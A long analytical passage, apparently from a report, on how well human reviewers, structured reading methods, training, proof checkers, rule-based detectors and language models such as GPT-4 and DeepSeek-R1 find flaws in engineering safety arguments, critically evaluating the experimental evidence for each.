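In a safety review, the reviewer usually knows the company or consultancy that wrote the document, so trust in the author could have a similar effect. The medical evidence is more reassuring. Hiding the authors' names made no significant difference to how many weaknesses Godlee's reviewers reported, and those reviewers were experts writing full reports, which is closer to safety work than rating online comments. However, Godlee and colleagues compared known with unknown authors, not trusted with distrusted ones, so a reviewer might still be lenient with a respected engineering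 firm.

### How far the results apply to safety cases

One person reading a long safety case at ordinary speed would probably find fewer than 30% of the errors, while a team of specialists told to attack the argument and given weeks to do it would probably find more. Nobody has measured either rate, so these are judgements based on the following differences.

**Length** should lower the detection rate. A medical paper is a few pages long, and Godlee's seems to have been shorter still, whereas the argument and evidence in a safety case can fill many volumes. The reviewer has more text to read and more connections to check, because a claim in one chapter may depend on an assumption in another. A document with 10 sections has 45 pairs of sections that could conflict, and one with 100 sections has 4,950.

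Reviewers should find more errors when they have more time, provided that the time increases with the document's length. BMJ reviewers spent a little under two hours on each paper, according to the figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent nearly 80 working days on it in total, but few safety cases get that much time.

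The effect of domain knowledge depends on how the regulator chooses its reviewers. The medical experiments used experienced reviewers, and the BMJ experiment also used topics that required no specialism. A safety case for an aircraft may involve software, metal fatigue, fire and pilot behaviour, and no one knows all of these well. A generalist working alone should therefore find fewer flaws than the medical reviewers did. Specialists who each review the part they know could find more, though they might miss flaws where their parts meet. Medical reviewers also had widely accepted rules for a good randomised trial, while reviewers of safety arguments have much less guidance.

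Higher stakes should make safety reviewers more careful than the BMJ's volunteers, who were unpaid and knew that nobody would act on the papers, because a missed flaw in a safety case can kill people. Safety reviewers also have more reason to keep looking after finding a fatal flaw, since the authors will normally fix the case and resubmit it. But high stakes also bring pressure to approve, because a project team that has worked on an aircraft for years won't welcome a long list of objections.

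**Teams** should find more than individuals. Suppose a document has nine errors, of which three are easy (60% of reviewers find each) and six are hard (13% find each). One reviewer finds 29% of them on average. Three reviewers working independently would together find

$$\frac{3\,(1-0.4^3) + 6\,(1-0.87^3)}{9} \approx 54\%.$$

This is a large gain, but below the 64% that three reviewers would reach if all nine errors were equally hard, because they keep finding the same easy ones. The gain shrinks further if the reviewers talk before reading, or if each assumes somebody else has checked the difficult parts.

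Reviewers should find more flaws when they know some are present, but safety reviewers usually don't know this. Some BMJ reviewers discovered that the experimenters had corrupted published papers, and then searched harder. The papers were also so bad that any close reader would soon have become suspicious. Reviewers get no such warning from a safety case with one serious flaw among hundreds of sound steps. But a team told to assume the system is dangerous, as DeepMind's reviewers did, starts out more suspicious than most people in the medical experiments.

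A safety case also argues for a welcome conclusion, which may make reviewers less critical. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of the same paper. One version reported a positive main finding, and the other reported no difference between the treatments. Reviewers found fewer errors in the positive version and rated its methods higher, although the methods were identical.

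## What helps reviewers find more flaws?

Reviewers might find more flaws if they read in a more structured way, had training, worked with more colleagues, or deliberately looked for ways the claim could be false. Researchers have tested the first three in experiments, but not with safety cases. Engineers have reported their experience of using the fourth on real systems, but without a control group.

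### Ways of reading a software document

Software engineers often inspect requirements and designs before anyone writes the program, because mistakes cost less to fix at that stage. Several reviewers read the document alone and then meet to pool what they found. Experimenters have compared four ways of doing the reading:

- In ad hoc reading, reviewers get no guidance and rely on their experience.
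- In checklist reading, every reviewer works through the same questions, such as whether the document clearly defines all interfaces.
- In scenario-based reading, each reviewer follows a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, and different reviewers get different classes.
- Perspective-based reading is a type of scenario-based reading in which each reviewer takes the role of somebody who will use the document. A reviewer in the role of tester, for example, writes test cases and works out by hand what the design would do with them.

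Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, compared the first three. They had 48 graduate students, and later 18 professional developers, work in teams of three on the requirements for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant. The documents contained 26 and 42 known faults, none of them planted. Reviewers had two hours to read each one. The teams found these shares of the faults on average:

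| Method | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control | Students, water level | Students, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 24% | 27% | 43% | 31% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% | 41% | 24% |
| Scenarios | 43% | 33% | 57% | 45% |

Compared with the other two methods combined, scenarios raised the overall detection rate from 21% to 38% for professionals and from 35% to 51% for students. The checklist didn't help either group. Professionals did significantly worse with it than with no guidance, although each average for professionals comes from only two teams.

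The scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered, yet teams that used scenarios found more faults in total. This is probably because a checklist question gives a topic without explaining how to check it, and because three people with the same list repeat much of each other's work. The result may be slightly too favourable to scenarios, because teams that started with them also used them for the second document, so if those teams were unusually able, their ability counted twice.

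### Why later experiments disagree

*An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) compared checklists with perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer reads as a designer, tester or implementer. The 18 practitioners used both methods to inspect software design diagrams. They had mostly worked as programmers, and none had taken part in an inspection before. Teams using perspectives found 58% of the defects on average, about 1.4 times as many as teams using a checklist. They spent 56 minutes of working time per defect, less than half as much as the checklist teams.

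Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, got a different result with 59 students at Osaka University. They planted 15 defects in each of two sets of diagrams. Individual students found 69% of the defects with perspective-based reading and 70% with a checklist, so the two methods seemed to work about equally well.

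The other figures show that it wasn't one. Students who read from one perspective took 51 minutes on average and needed about 10 minutes per defect, so they must have found only about 5 of the 15 defects. Students with a checklist took 63 minutes at about 6 minutes per defect, which gives about 10 defects. The 69% therefore seems to be a share of the defects in the diagrams that each perspective covered, whereas the checklist students had to read all the diagrams.

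This also explains why checklists won when Sabaliauskaite and colleagues combined the students' results into imaginary teams of three. Seven of the 15 defects were in diagrams that only one of the three perspectives covered, so a perspective team had one chance of finding each of them, at roughly 69%. A checklist team had three chances. If each member independently finds 70% of the defects, the team finds

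$$1 - 0.3^3 \approx 97\%.$$

Dividing the work is therefore a poor idea when any attentive reader would find most of the defects. It makes more sense when the defects are hard to find, as they seem to have been for the practitioners, whose teams of three still missed 42% with the better method. Safety arguments are probably closer to the second case, because the two reviewers in the 2006 study found mostly different flaws.

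The experimenters may also have influenced the results, because they usually write both the scenarios and the competing checklist and can easily put more care into the method they favour. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments and found no clear benefit for teams. On requirements documents, perspectives did better than ad hoc reading but worse than checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias. His paper came from the Fraunhofer institute where most of Laitenberger's team had worked, so he had no obvious reason to judge the method harshly.

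### What this implies for a list of fallacies

Laitenberger and colleagues describe four weaknesses of checklists. Checklist questions come from past defects, so readers may overlook new kinds of defects. Checklists often contain too many questions and few instructions for answering them. Readers don't have to record how they reached their answers. Every reader has to check everything and may be overwhelmed by the detail.

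The list of 33 fallacies has most of these weaknesses if a reviewer only uses it to tick off names. A reviewer can't learn from a name such as "unjustified comparison" how to decide whether a comparison is unjustified. Grouping the entries by type of argument helps with the amount of detail, but it doesn't supply the missing instructions.

A team could instead turn parts of the list into procedures and give each reviewer a different one. For example:

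- One reviewer writes down what each piece of evidence measured and under what conditions, before looking at the claim it supports. The reviewer then compares the two.
- Another finds every place where the argument divides a system into parts, lists the pairs of parts that share a border, a power supply or an operator, and looks for a claim about each pair.
- A third copies out every sentence that contains an important word, such as "tested" or "adequate", and checks that its meaning stays the same.

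For the bus company's gate, the first reviewer would write down "200 contacts with a steel post" and then see that the claim was about pedestrians. The second procedure would have exposed the missing handovers in the whole-airspace study. None of the three procedures would reveal that the gate rolls away in a power cut, so at least one more reviewer should read the argument without following a procedure. Nobody seems to have tried such procedures on safety arguments.

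Telling reviewers what kind of flaw to look for takes much less effort. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, mostly experienced developers, review a code change that contained security vulnerabilities. Reviewers told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as those who weren't. Two other groups received the same instructions plus a checklist, but neither checklist made a significant further difference, even though the experimenters had tailored one of them to the vulnerabilities in the code.

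The effect may be smaller for safety cases, because many reviewers already know to examine the reasoning. But some practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed also used "review" to mean checking spelling and notation. A project manager who asks for a review could at least specify that reviewers should judge whether each step of the argument follows.

More detailed guidance may help beginners with easy material. The research magazine Horizons describes an experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves with 70 participants, some of whom had a checklist that explained what to check, where and when. The checklist helped inexperienced reviewers find more errors in simple code, but it did not help them with a complex task, which a large safety argument more closely resembles.

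### Half an hour of training

In 2023, Hruschka and Appel tested whether a short lesson helps people recognise fallacies (*Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*). Half of their 116 German undergraduates spent about 30 minutes reading about five fallacies and answering practice questions. The other half had a similar lesson on fake news. Before the lesson, only 3 of the 58 students in the fallacy group recognised that all five sample arguments were fallacious.

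About a week later, everyone judged 12 fallacious arguments and explained what was wrong with them. The students who had spent half an hour learning about fallacies scored 1.07 standard deviations higher on average than the others, which is a large effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical student in this group did better than about 86% of the other group.

However, the test was rather favourable to the lesson. The second session began with four more practice questions about the lesson, which refreshed the students' memories before the test. The test also included only three sound arguments, which did not count towards the score. A student who had merely become more suspicious would have gained points for calling arguments fallacious, though not for explaining why. The experiment therefore can't show whether Boudry is right to worry that students who learn about fallacies start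 to see them everywhere.

It is also unclear how much the lesson would help with a safety case. The two groups were about equally good at telling real news from fake news. This is a demanding comparison, because the other group had studied fake news, but it provides no evidence that knowing about fallacies helps more than knowing the subject. Only two of the five fallacies, begging the question (a form of circular argument) and inferring a cause from a correlation, match entries on the list of 33.

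#### Risk analysts and confirmation bias

Training could also target the habit of looking for evidence that one is right. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested such training on 71 experts who had helped a European government assess risks such as floods, nuclear accidents and terrorism. These experts made up more than half of the country's national risk analysts, and their work is closer to safety assessment than that of most participants in psychology experiments. For comparison, 118 master's students took the same training.

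The session lasted about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked in groups on a case about a racing team, which teachers had adapted from NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before and after the session, they answered questions about which evidence they would use to test a hypothesis. In a classic puzzle of this sort, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Many people turn over a card showing 4, which can't refute the rule, and ignore a card showing 7, which would refute it if the other side had a vowel.

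The 56 analysts and 116 students who completed both questionnaires showed significantly less confirmation bias after the training. The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, but improved about as much. After the training, the analysts' average bias was still above 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, both on questions about risk and on general questions.

The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the questions. Half of each group got the two sets of questions in reverse order, so the improvement didn't come from the second set being easier. But everyone took the second test on the same day, and nobody checked whether the analysts' later risk assessments improved. Most of the benefit of training the BMJ's reviewers had faded about six months later.

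### How many reviewers?

American intelligence agencies have standards for the reasoning in their analysts' reports. At the University of Melbourne, 15 people with, or working towards, research degrees in the humanities used these standards to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The eight criteria included clear logic, honest treatment of uncertainty and consideration of alternatives. Before scoring, the reviewers spent two hours practising and agreeing on what the criteria meant.

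Even so, their individual scores were unreliable. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports rather than between the raters. A value below 0.40 is considered poor, and 0.60 or higher is considered good.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

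Averaging helps because one rater's leniency tends to cancel another's severity. If a single rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters should have a reliability of about

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.37$, this gives 0.64 for three raters, close to the measured value. The researchers recommended at least three raters and warned that real problems would be harder than the invented ones.

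Better criteria can partly make up for having fewer raters. Raters agreed very little on one of the eight criteria, the use of pictures and charts. Dropping it raised the reliability of three raters to 0.76, almost as high as that of six raters using all eight. Raters also complained that a report could earn marks for its headings even if the reasoning under them was weak. If a safety regulator scored arguments this way, it would encourage companies to add headings without improving their reasoning.

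The experiment did not test whether reports with high scores had correct conclusions. Scoring a report is also a different task from finding its flaws. A regulator can average reviewers' scores but should combine their lists of objections, because a flaw that only one reviewer noticed may be the serious one.

Pooling also increases false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 10% of the sound steps, together they will object to about 27% of them ($1 - 0.9^3$). Someone then has to decide which objections are right, and a meeting may be a bad place to do it. In Porter and Votta's experiment, the professionals found an extra 5.0% of the faults in meetings, on average, but lost 6.7% that a member had already found alone. The students gained 3.9% and lost 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked reviewers out of correct objections, or that reviewers had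 forgotten the details. A safer procedure is to keep every reviewer's written list and have the author answer each item.

### Looking for reasons why the claim is false

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for products such as cars, in which a software fault can kill. Between 2010 and 2016 it prepared several safety cases for this system, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification it switched to eliminative argumentation, which means listing reasons why a safety claim could be false and removing them one by one. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the engineers then found more than 20 problems they had previously missed. They could fix some at once, but for others the company had to send the certification body 13 requests for permission to make the changes over time.

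One of the problems concerned static analysis, in which software examines a program for likely errors without running it. Programmers at QNX had to publish the results whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, the people preparing the safety case had asked programmers whether they followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews seemed to confirm it.

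In 2018 the question changed to whether anyone could think of a time when the rule had *not* been followed, and some programmers could. They always published the results with the first version of a change, but they didn't always publish new results after making corrections the reviewer asked for. A late correction could therefore have introduced an error that the analysis would have caught. The programmers had worried about this for some time but had never thought it serious enough to report.

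The old question was whether the programmers had followed the rule in every review, and the new one was whether anyone knew of a review in which they hadn't. Logically these are the same question, but people answer the first from a general impression and the second by searching their memories for an exception. People can also remember breaches that a small audit would miss. If programmers had broken the rule in 5% of reviews, an audit of 20 random reviews would have had about a 36% chance of finding no breach ($0.95^{20}$).

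An outside reviewer with only the safety case could not have found this problem, because only the programmers knew the necessary fact. The same is true of another of Hobbs's examples, a list of known bugs that the company did not always send to customers on schedule. His third example is closer to a fallacy. QNX introduced faults into its operating system to see how it would cope, but these faults turned out not to be truly representative of the random errors that occur in use. A reviewer might have suspected this from the documents, as with the steel post in the tests of the bus company's gate.

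#### How much the QNX result proves

QNX had no control group. Its engineers might have found some of the problems in 2018 with any new method, or by spending more time. Some of the problems may also have arisen after the 2016 safety case. Hobbs doesn't report how many hours the work took or how serious most of the problems were. He says the engineers raised many other doubts and eliminated most of them, but he doesn't give a count, so readers can't tell how much work the false alarms caused.

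Hobbs worked for the company, which benefits if customers believe its product is now safer. He had also criticised conventional safety arguments for encouraging confirmation bias, so he probably hoped the new method would succeed. But a company gains little by announcing that six certified safety cases had missed problems, so he is unlikely to have invented those problems.

The six earlier attempts are the best reason to take the result seriously. In each, the engineers had prepared the argument in two notations, one for the auditors and one to convince themselves, so they had already had opportunities to find the problems. The result is fairly good evidence that deliberate doubt can uncover problems that ordinary preparation misses, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

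It may also be the same case as the product with about 25 new problems in the interviews by Diemert and colleagues, so the two accounts may not be independent evidence.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) provide better records of how much effort eliminative argumentation takes and what people find with it, in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*. They applied it to the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beams. A single beam carries as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. If the beam becomes unstable, the protection system has to steer it into a large graphite block before it damages the machine.

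Three engineers from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student built the argument from public documents. It had 506 elements, including 105 defeaters, and took 91.9 workdays to build. Viger and colleagues call this effort negligible compared with the ten years CERN spent building the collider and the roughly $200 million the protection system cost. At an assumed $1,000 per workday, the argument would have cost about $92,000, or 0.05% of what the protection system cost.

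Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument. The team had initially listed 15 defeaters, and the experts could explain how CERN had dealt with five of them. They confirmed the other ten as relevant doubts that the public documents did not deal with in detail. CERN's engineers may still have discussed these ten in private or known the answers.

The method also helped the team notice connections between subsystems. For example, one engineer argued that the absorbers could take the heat of a stray beam. This is true for a beam of normal density, but the absorbers don't control the density. Writing down this doubt led the team to the beam-monitoring part of the argument, which answered it. All six links the team found between branches of the argument arose from defeaters in this way. The whole-airspace study had left out such links.

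Viger and colleagues report a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.94. Precision is the share of the reported defeaters that the experts accepted as relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant defeaters that the team had reported:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{102}{102 + 0} = 1, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{102}{102 + 6} \approx 0.94.$$

The 6 in the recall calculation counts the defeaters that the experts added or that the team had wrongly dismissed. The calculation omits any doubt that occurred to nobody, so recall here differs from a detection rate measured with planted errors. The experts also commented on a finished argument, which may have drawn their attention to what was already there. The precision is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the defeaters concerned risks that CERN's documents already discussed.

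Several team members work for Critical Systems Labs, which sells this kind of analysis, and three CERN engineers are co-authors. But the team published the whole argument, so outsiders can check it.

The collider project took about nine workdays for each of the ten doubts that the public documents had not covered, though it also produced a complete argument. For a safety manager, the amount of effort matters less than what else it could have achieved. An ordinary hazard analysis might have found the same ten doubts with less work, or missed most of them. Viger and colleagues did not compare the two methods, but other researchers could use their published argument to do so.

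## Can software find the flaws?

A team of four took about 92 workdays to find ten new doubts about the Large Hadron Collider, so software that did even part of the search would be valuable. Engineers have tried three kinds of software. A proof checker tests whether each step of an argument follows logically, a rule-based detector searches for patterns typical of particular fallacies, and a language model processes the argument as ordinary text and generates comments on it.

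### The case for proof checking

In papers from 2010 and 2013, which Graydon quotes, John Rushby proposed that engineers translate as much of a safety argument as they can into symbols and have a program check that the conclusion follows. Some parts, such as appeals to expert judgement, can't be turned into proofs. For these, reviewers would read the supporting document and, if it satisfied them, add its claim as an axiom, which the program accepts without proof. Because the program would check the logic, the experts would have more time to examine the premises.

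Reviewers could also use the program to explore the argument by removing premises. Suppose the bus company's proof that its gate is safe includes the premise that a rail keeps the gate from falling. If a reviewer deletes this premise and the proof fails, the conclusion depends on the rail, so the engineer's inspection of it deserves close attention. If the proof still works, the argument did not need the premise.

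Rushby acknowledged the effort is worthwhile only if faulty logic is a significant hazard in real safety cases. He suspected it might be, because theorem provers (programs that construct and check proofs) had found subtle flaws in his own proofs about software. He called for experiments to find out.

Graydon replies that nobody has shown that the problem exists. He found 20 papers that proposed some kind of formal safety or security argument. Eleven proposed putting the argument's content into symbolic logic, but only one tried to show that existing arguments contain errors a machine could find. That paper's evidence was the 2006 study of three safety cases, and none of the seven kinds of flaw in that study is strictly formal.

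### Flaws that pass the check

Graydon uses a tiny program to show how a machine can "prove" something false. The program contains three statements:

- The Desert Bank is a bank.
- A bank is adjacent to a river.
- If X is a Z, and a Z is adjacent to Y, then X is adjacent to Y.

Put the Desert Bank for X, "bank" for Z and "river" for Y, and the last statement gives

$$\text{IsA}(d,b) \wedge \text{Adjacent}(b,r) \Rightarrow \text{Adjacent}(d,r).$$

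The program therefore derives the conclusion that the Desert Bank is next to a river. Each statement is true in some sense, and the step is valid. But the Desert Bank is a business that looks after money, and the banks next to rivers are strips of land. The program uses one symbol, $b$, for both. It could not derive the conclusion if it had separate symbols, $b_1$ and $b_2$, but somebody would have to notice the two meanings before choosing those symbols, and would then have found the flaw without the program's help.

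Omitted evidence passes for a different reason. Suppose the bus company writes the rule

$$\text{ReversesAtPost} \Rightarrow \text{SafeForPedestrians}$$

and supplies the trials with the steel post as evidence. The proof is complete. A checker would complain about missing trials with a soft object only if the rule required them, as in

$$\text{ReversesAtPost} \wedge \text{ReversesAtSoftObject} \Rightarrow \text{SafeForPedestrians}.$$

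So it can detect missing evidence only if the author knew that evidence was needed.

Software can also miss faulty composition. The whole-airspace study could have included a rule that the airspace is safe if every region is safe, and a checker would have applied it correctly. Graydon points out that a theorem prover can't determine how things in the real world interact. The symbols in the rule would not show that controllers hand aircraft over at the borders between regions.

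The remaining kinds of flaw can get past the software in much the same way. An author can write a rule that a specified training course is valid, or that what holds for some members of a set holds for all of them. Irrelevant premises don't affect the proof unless an author writes a rule that uses them. If a program then calculates confidence from the number of supporting premises, the irrelevant ones will raise it.

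Graydon also rejects the idea that software should check the steps of an argument while people check its premises. In his example, someone measures how long a piece of software takes to run, wrongly assuming that nothing ever interrupts it. A reviewer who sees only the premise "this task takes at most 250 milliseconds" may find the measurements adequate. The premise becomes dangerous when the argument uses it to show that a brake will respond in time, because interruptions could delay the response. (The units and the brake are additions to his example.) A more careful author would have written "when uninterrupted" into the premise, but a reviewer can't rely on that.

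### What proof checking can still do

A checker will find any formal fallacy in the part of an argument that engineers have translated into formal logic. One textbook lists eight such fallacies, including a conclusion that is also one of its own premises, premises that contradict each other, and the "if A then B; B; therefore A" pattern from the gate example. This is useful in an argument with 500 elements, where two contradictory claims can be far apart. A checker can also repeat the whole search after every change to the system, which a human reviewer is unlikely to do.

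Writing out rules in full may also help people find informal flaws. Rushby discusses an argument that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground, and in transition between them. This shows that the part is always safe only if it has no other modes of operation. A checker would reject the proof until the author stated this assumption, and a reviewer could then ask whether maintenance in a hangar is another mode. A GSN diagram with a box for each of the three modes would look complete without the assumption.

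The main drawback is that fewer people can read a formal argument. Graydon quotes two researchers who expressed the claim that a drone's "Detect and Avoid function is correct" in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Their formula seems to mean that if an obstacle comes too close, the distance must not reach zero before it is back above the minimum. They conceded that the argument has to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in temporal logic. In another project, some industrial partners saw no use for the formal part of a security argument and wanted to skip to the informal part. If managers and mechanical engineers misunderstand a formal argument, they may introduce more errors than the checker removes.

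Proof checking is much more clearly useful for evidence about software. A program and its specification can both be formal already, so a proof that they match requires little translation. But such a proof doesn't show that the specification is safe.

### A detector built from rules

Yuan and colleagues tried to get past the limits of pure logic by giving some of the symbols fixed meanings. They read the whole-airspace study, counted its most frequent terms, such as "hazards", "process" and "integrity level", and built a vocabulary from them. Some symbols name things, such as a system or a standard. Others pick out something that belongs to a thing, such as the process that produced a system. Predicates combine these into a sentence. "The process of system x meets standard y" becomes

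$$\text{MeetsStandard}(\text{processOf}(x),\, y).$$

Once an argument is in this form, software can look for patterns that suggest particular fallacies. Yuan and colleagues describe how it would deal with six:

| Fallacy | What the software would do |
|---|---|
| Appeal to improper authority | Look up the cited authority or standard in a database of fields of expertise |
| Fallacious use of language | Use separate symbols for words such as "safe" and "reliable", so that authors can't confuse them |
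| Faulty analogy | Look for "x is like y, and y is safe, so x is safe" with no premise that the differences are minor |
| Circular argument | Trace the chain of support and look for a claim that leads back to itself |
| Fallacious composition | Look for "the parts are safe, so the whole is safe" with no premise about interactions |
| Confusing necessary and sufficient conditions | Look for "safe under condition c" in support of "safe" without any condition |

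This is an advance on proof checking because the patterns contain a little engineering knowledge. A proof checker would accept a rule that safe parts make a safe whole, but this detector would flag it. However, the detector checks only whether a premise is present, not whether it is true. For composition, the required premise is that the parts do not interact. Regions of airspace always interact, because aircraft cross their borders. The detector would therefore warn an author who had carefully shown that handovers are safe, but not one who falsely wrote that the regions do not interact.

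The detector also leaves out most of the flaws that matter. Yuan and colleagues postponed work on ten other fallacies, including omission of key evidence, hasty generalisation and using the wrong reasons. Even if the detector worked perfectly on its six fallacies, it would have covered at most 12 of the 45 flaws in the 2006 study. Somebody also has to translate every sentence into symbols first. A translator who renders "dependable" as "safe" is guessing what the author meant, and the symbols no longer contain the ambiguity.

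Yuan and colleagues added fallacy detection to the York group's tool for review dialogues. They published no detection results and acknowledged that they had not adequately addressed evaluation. They suggested running the detector on the three cases from the 2006 study. Two of those cases would be a good test, but the third, the whole-airspace study, would be too easy because they took their vocabulary from it.

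### Language models as a source of doubts

A language model can read a safety argument as ordinary text, so nobody has to translate it into logic. Whether it would improve a review depends on how many real flaws it finds, how many false alarms it raises, and whether reviewers miss fewer flaws with it than without it. The main studies of safety arguments provide a rough estimate of only the first. They include no count of false alarms against an agreed standard and no comparison of reviewers with and without a model.

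The earliest results are mostly of historical interest. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They gave it claims from two safety arguments, one at a time, with no other information about the systems, and told it to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the defeaters. People had already written 103 defeaters for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system and 20 for the battery of a small drone. For each system, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of these, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

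GPT-3.5 mostly missed defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider relies on the loss of a 10-megahertz signal to trigger removal of the beam. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it. The model did not raise this doubt. The steel-post mistake in the gate argument also depends on the unstated assumption that an arm will press the safety strip as a post does.

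When Gohar and Lutz asked for more defeaters for the drone, they got five new ones that they judged feasible. One was that the drone might drain its battery dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. They also got repetitive and far-fetched suggestions, such as problems caused by budget constraints, but didn't report how many. The high match rate is hard to interpret without that number, because a model that writes 30 doubts about each claim will match some of the analysts' doubts just by writing so many.

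Also in 2024, Viger's team, which included members of the group that built the collider argument, had GPT-4 write 172 defeaters, 75 for a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 for the collider. Each had to state what was wrong, where in the argument, and why. Two reviewers marked each part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner analysed the marks in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026). Each reviewer gave the "why" part the top mark in about 70% of the defeaters (55 and 50 of the cruise-control ones, and 65 and 69 of the collider ones).

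But they didn't agree on which 70%. For cruise control they gave the same mark to 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 56%, when chance alone would produce 57%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was therefore

$$\frac{0.56 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx -0.02.$$

For the collider it was 0.15, only slightly better, so the marks are a poor basis for saying which of GPT-4's doubts were false alarms.

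### Can software judge the doubts?

In work posted in July 2026, Rohlinger and colleagues tried to replace the reviewers' inconsistent marks with automatic ones. They used BERT, a language model much older and smaller than recent ones, to turn each defeater into a list of 768 numbers, and trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the marks from these numbers. Some versions also used the defeater's position in the argument and its similarity to the claims around it. They trained the classifiers mainly on the defeaters on which the two reviewers had agreed, and tested them on 92 on which the reviewers had mostly disagreed, 42 for cruise control and 50 for the collider.

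They report an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A perfect score is 1. Here the scores for the three possible marks are averaged, with more weight on the common ones.

The 0.84 is much less impressive than it looks, because it seems to count an answer as correct if it matches either reviewer. When one reviewer has given a 1 and the other a 2, either mark will match somebody. One of the simple classifiers scored 0.88 on the "why" part for cruise control, the joint highest score in the study. Measured against each reviewer separately, it scored only 0.50 and 0.38. A program that gave every defeater a 2 would do equally well. The first reviewer gave 64% of these defeaters a 2, so the program's score would be

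$$0.64 \times \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 1}{0.64 + 1} \approx 0.50.$$

The version Rohlinger and colleagues preferred has a similar problem. It gave the top mark to the "why" part of 86 of the 92 test defeaters, while each reviewer gave it to 56. Across all versions, scores against a single reviewer ranged from 0.32 to 0.76.

Rohlinger and colleagues also say that their method improved agreement by about 40%. But their baseline is the agreement between the two reviewers on defeaters selected mainly because the reviewers disagreed, so almost any alternative would look better. For the "what" and "why" parts, the preferred version's kappa with either reviewer was at most 0.34 and sometimes below zero.

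The team acknowledge that their classifiers lack human understanding of context and can miss information specific to a field. The method also needs expert marks to learn from. Even if it reproduced those marks perfectly, a high mark would mean only that a defeater was specific and sounded reasonable. An engineer would still have to check whether the collider or car actually had the problem the defeater described.

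### Language models as reviewers

In *LLMs as Judges* (November 2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had language models do the whole review of a GSN argument. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published cases: a car's lane management system, the part of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts how other road users will move, an infusion pump for pain relief, and the security of an instant-messaging server. The team rewrote the diagrams, which had between 24 and 76 elements, as structured text.

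Each review covered one of four criteria from the GSN standard: whether the reader can follow how the evidence supports the claims, whether the diagram obeys the rules of the notation, whether it is complete and unambiguous, and whether the premises are strong enough to withstand criticism. The team tried a plain request, a request with step-by-step instructions, and those instructions plus an example review of a fifth case. They repeated everything five times, which produced 960 reviews.

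They had no agreed list of the flaws in the four cases, so they could not calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Two co-authors rated a sample of the reviews and agreed on guidelines, and then one of them rated all 960 for how informative, coherent and useful they were. On this scale, 1 is the best mark and 5 the worst. The averages over all three qualities were:

| Model | Plain request | Step-by-step instructions | Instructions and example |
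|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Better instructions clearly helped, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. But for criticism of the argument, the closest of the four criteria to finding fallacies, the reviews written with step-by-step instructions were detailed (averaging between 1.1 and 1.7 for informativeness) but not especially helpful (between 2.7 and 3.55 for usefulness).

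Some of the comments were correct. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the lack of support for the claim in the infusion pump's argument that "Overinfusion" is mitigated, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged the same gap, but also flagged a claim about underinfusion that did have evidence. The two claims had the same label, G3, which apparently caused the mistake.

Other comments were of doubtful value. One from DeepSeek-R1 was that Baidu's operational testing logs might not support two claims if the logs did not cover both design and operation. Nearly any evidence is open to this objection, and Gohar and colleagues have complained about published defeaters that are just as empty. All four models also marked references to outside documents as unclear when the models had not received those documents. A reviewer with access to the project's files would have to reject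 many of these objections.

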